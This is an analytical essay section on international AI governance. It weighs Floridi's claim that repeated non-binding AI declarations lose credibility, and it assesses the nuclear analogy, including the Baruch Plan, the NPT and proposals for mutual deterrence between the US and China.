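### Do repeated declarations wear out?

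Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that the growing number of declarations on AI does harm. He compares it to printing money, because each new unenforced declaration reduces the value of the rest, until governments and companies stop expecting anything to follow from them. Floridi thinks the warnings about AI are true, unlike the boy's false alarms in Aesop's fable, but that people have learned nobody will act on them.

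He describes three ways this happens. People tire of hearing that every summit is historic, come to see governance as a performance, and their distrust spreads to other institutions. Companies can sign everything without changing what they do. People who don't follow the details may conclude that somebody is in charge, which weakens the demand for real rules.

Floridi does not oppose all non-binding texts. He distinguishes those that lead towards binding rules from those that replace them, and suggests four signs of the useful kind:

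- a review date or an expiry date;
- a stated plan for a binding instrument, with a timetable;
- duties for particular actors;
- some monitoring or reporting.

He finds none of the four in the Bletchley or New Delhi declarations. By the same test, the texts of autumn 2026 are only slightly better. The Paris Call assigns specific duties to developers and governments but includes no monitoring, and the framework that António Guterres requested has a deadline but would not be a treaty.

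Other scholars think non-binding texts often prepare the way for binding ones. Chesterman points to human rights, where governments deliberately began with commitments that demanded little so that many states could accept them. Floridi himself cites European data protection law, which grew out of decades of non-binding frameworks. But he argues that Europe had a powerful regulator and a well-defined subject, and that AI has neither at the international level.

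Floridi offers little evidence that expert declarations are losing credibility. He cites psychological research on people who hear repeated alarms and see no consequences, but he doesn't measure whether officials take the latest declaration on AI less seriously than the first. Some of the history is evidence against this claim. The 1899 declaration on gas failed to prevent gas warfare, yet diplomats built on it in the 1920s. In Floridi's own account of the digital industry, fifteen years of empty voluntary codes ended in binding European laws. The codes' failure may have helped those laws pass by removing the companies' best argument against legislation.

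He says his argument would be wrong if successive declarations made a binding agreement more likely. The requests have become more specific since 2023, from a "global priority" to mandatory testing and an institution that could verify it. That is mild evidence against him, but the votes on autonomous weapons also became more demanding year after year without producing a treaty. Either way, his advice to scientists is sensible. An expert who helps draft several texts and sees none of the four signs should consider leaving, because their reputation may be lending credibility to a process that is making no progress.

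### The nuclear analogy

The statement on extinction compares the risk from AI with nuclear war, and Guterres and Altman have both suggested an agency like the IAEA. Critics object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI is a general technology that people use in most kinds of work. Governments built the first bombs, whereas private companies lead in AI. Software is easier to copy and hide than plutonium, and it changes faster than inspectors can write rules. People broadly agreed on what the bomb could do after Hiroshima, but they do not agree on what AI could do.

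Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It gives researchers concepts for thinking about rivalry and deterrence. It also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since American officials in 1946 seriously proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. Finally, it provides warnings, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got secrets out of even the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Ord therefore thinks a leading AI developer could not count on a long, safe lead to finish its safety research.

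This defence is a little too easy to make. Hatz included only works that set out to learn something from the nuclear case, and unsurprisingly they found it instructive. If a difference between the two technologies also counts as a lesson, any comparison would be instructive. The analogy is most useful where it leads to a specific prediction that could turn out wrong.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, draw one such prediction by contrasting two nuclear proposals. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If AI follows the same course, the United States and China will not agree on limits while either hopes to stay ahead. Dan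 Hendrycks, who organised the statement on extinction, and two co-authors have proposed a form of mutual vulnerability for AI. Each power would deter the other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its data centres.

The prediction could fail because AI poses a different kind of danger. Soviet leaders had most to fear from American bombs, and their own bombs made them feel safer. A government that believed AI might escape control would fear the systems its own companies were building, whether or not a rival was ahead. It could therefore have reason to limit those systems before it reached a balance with that rival.
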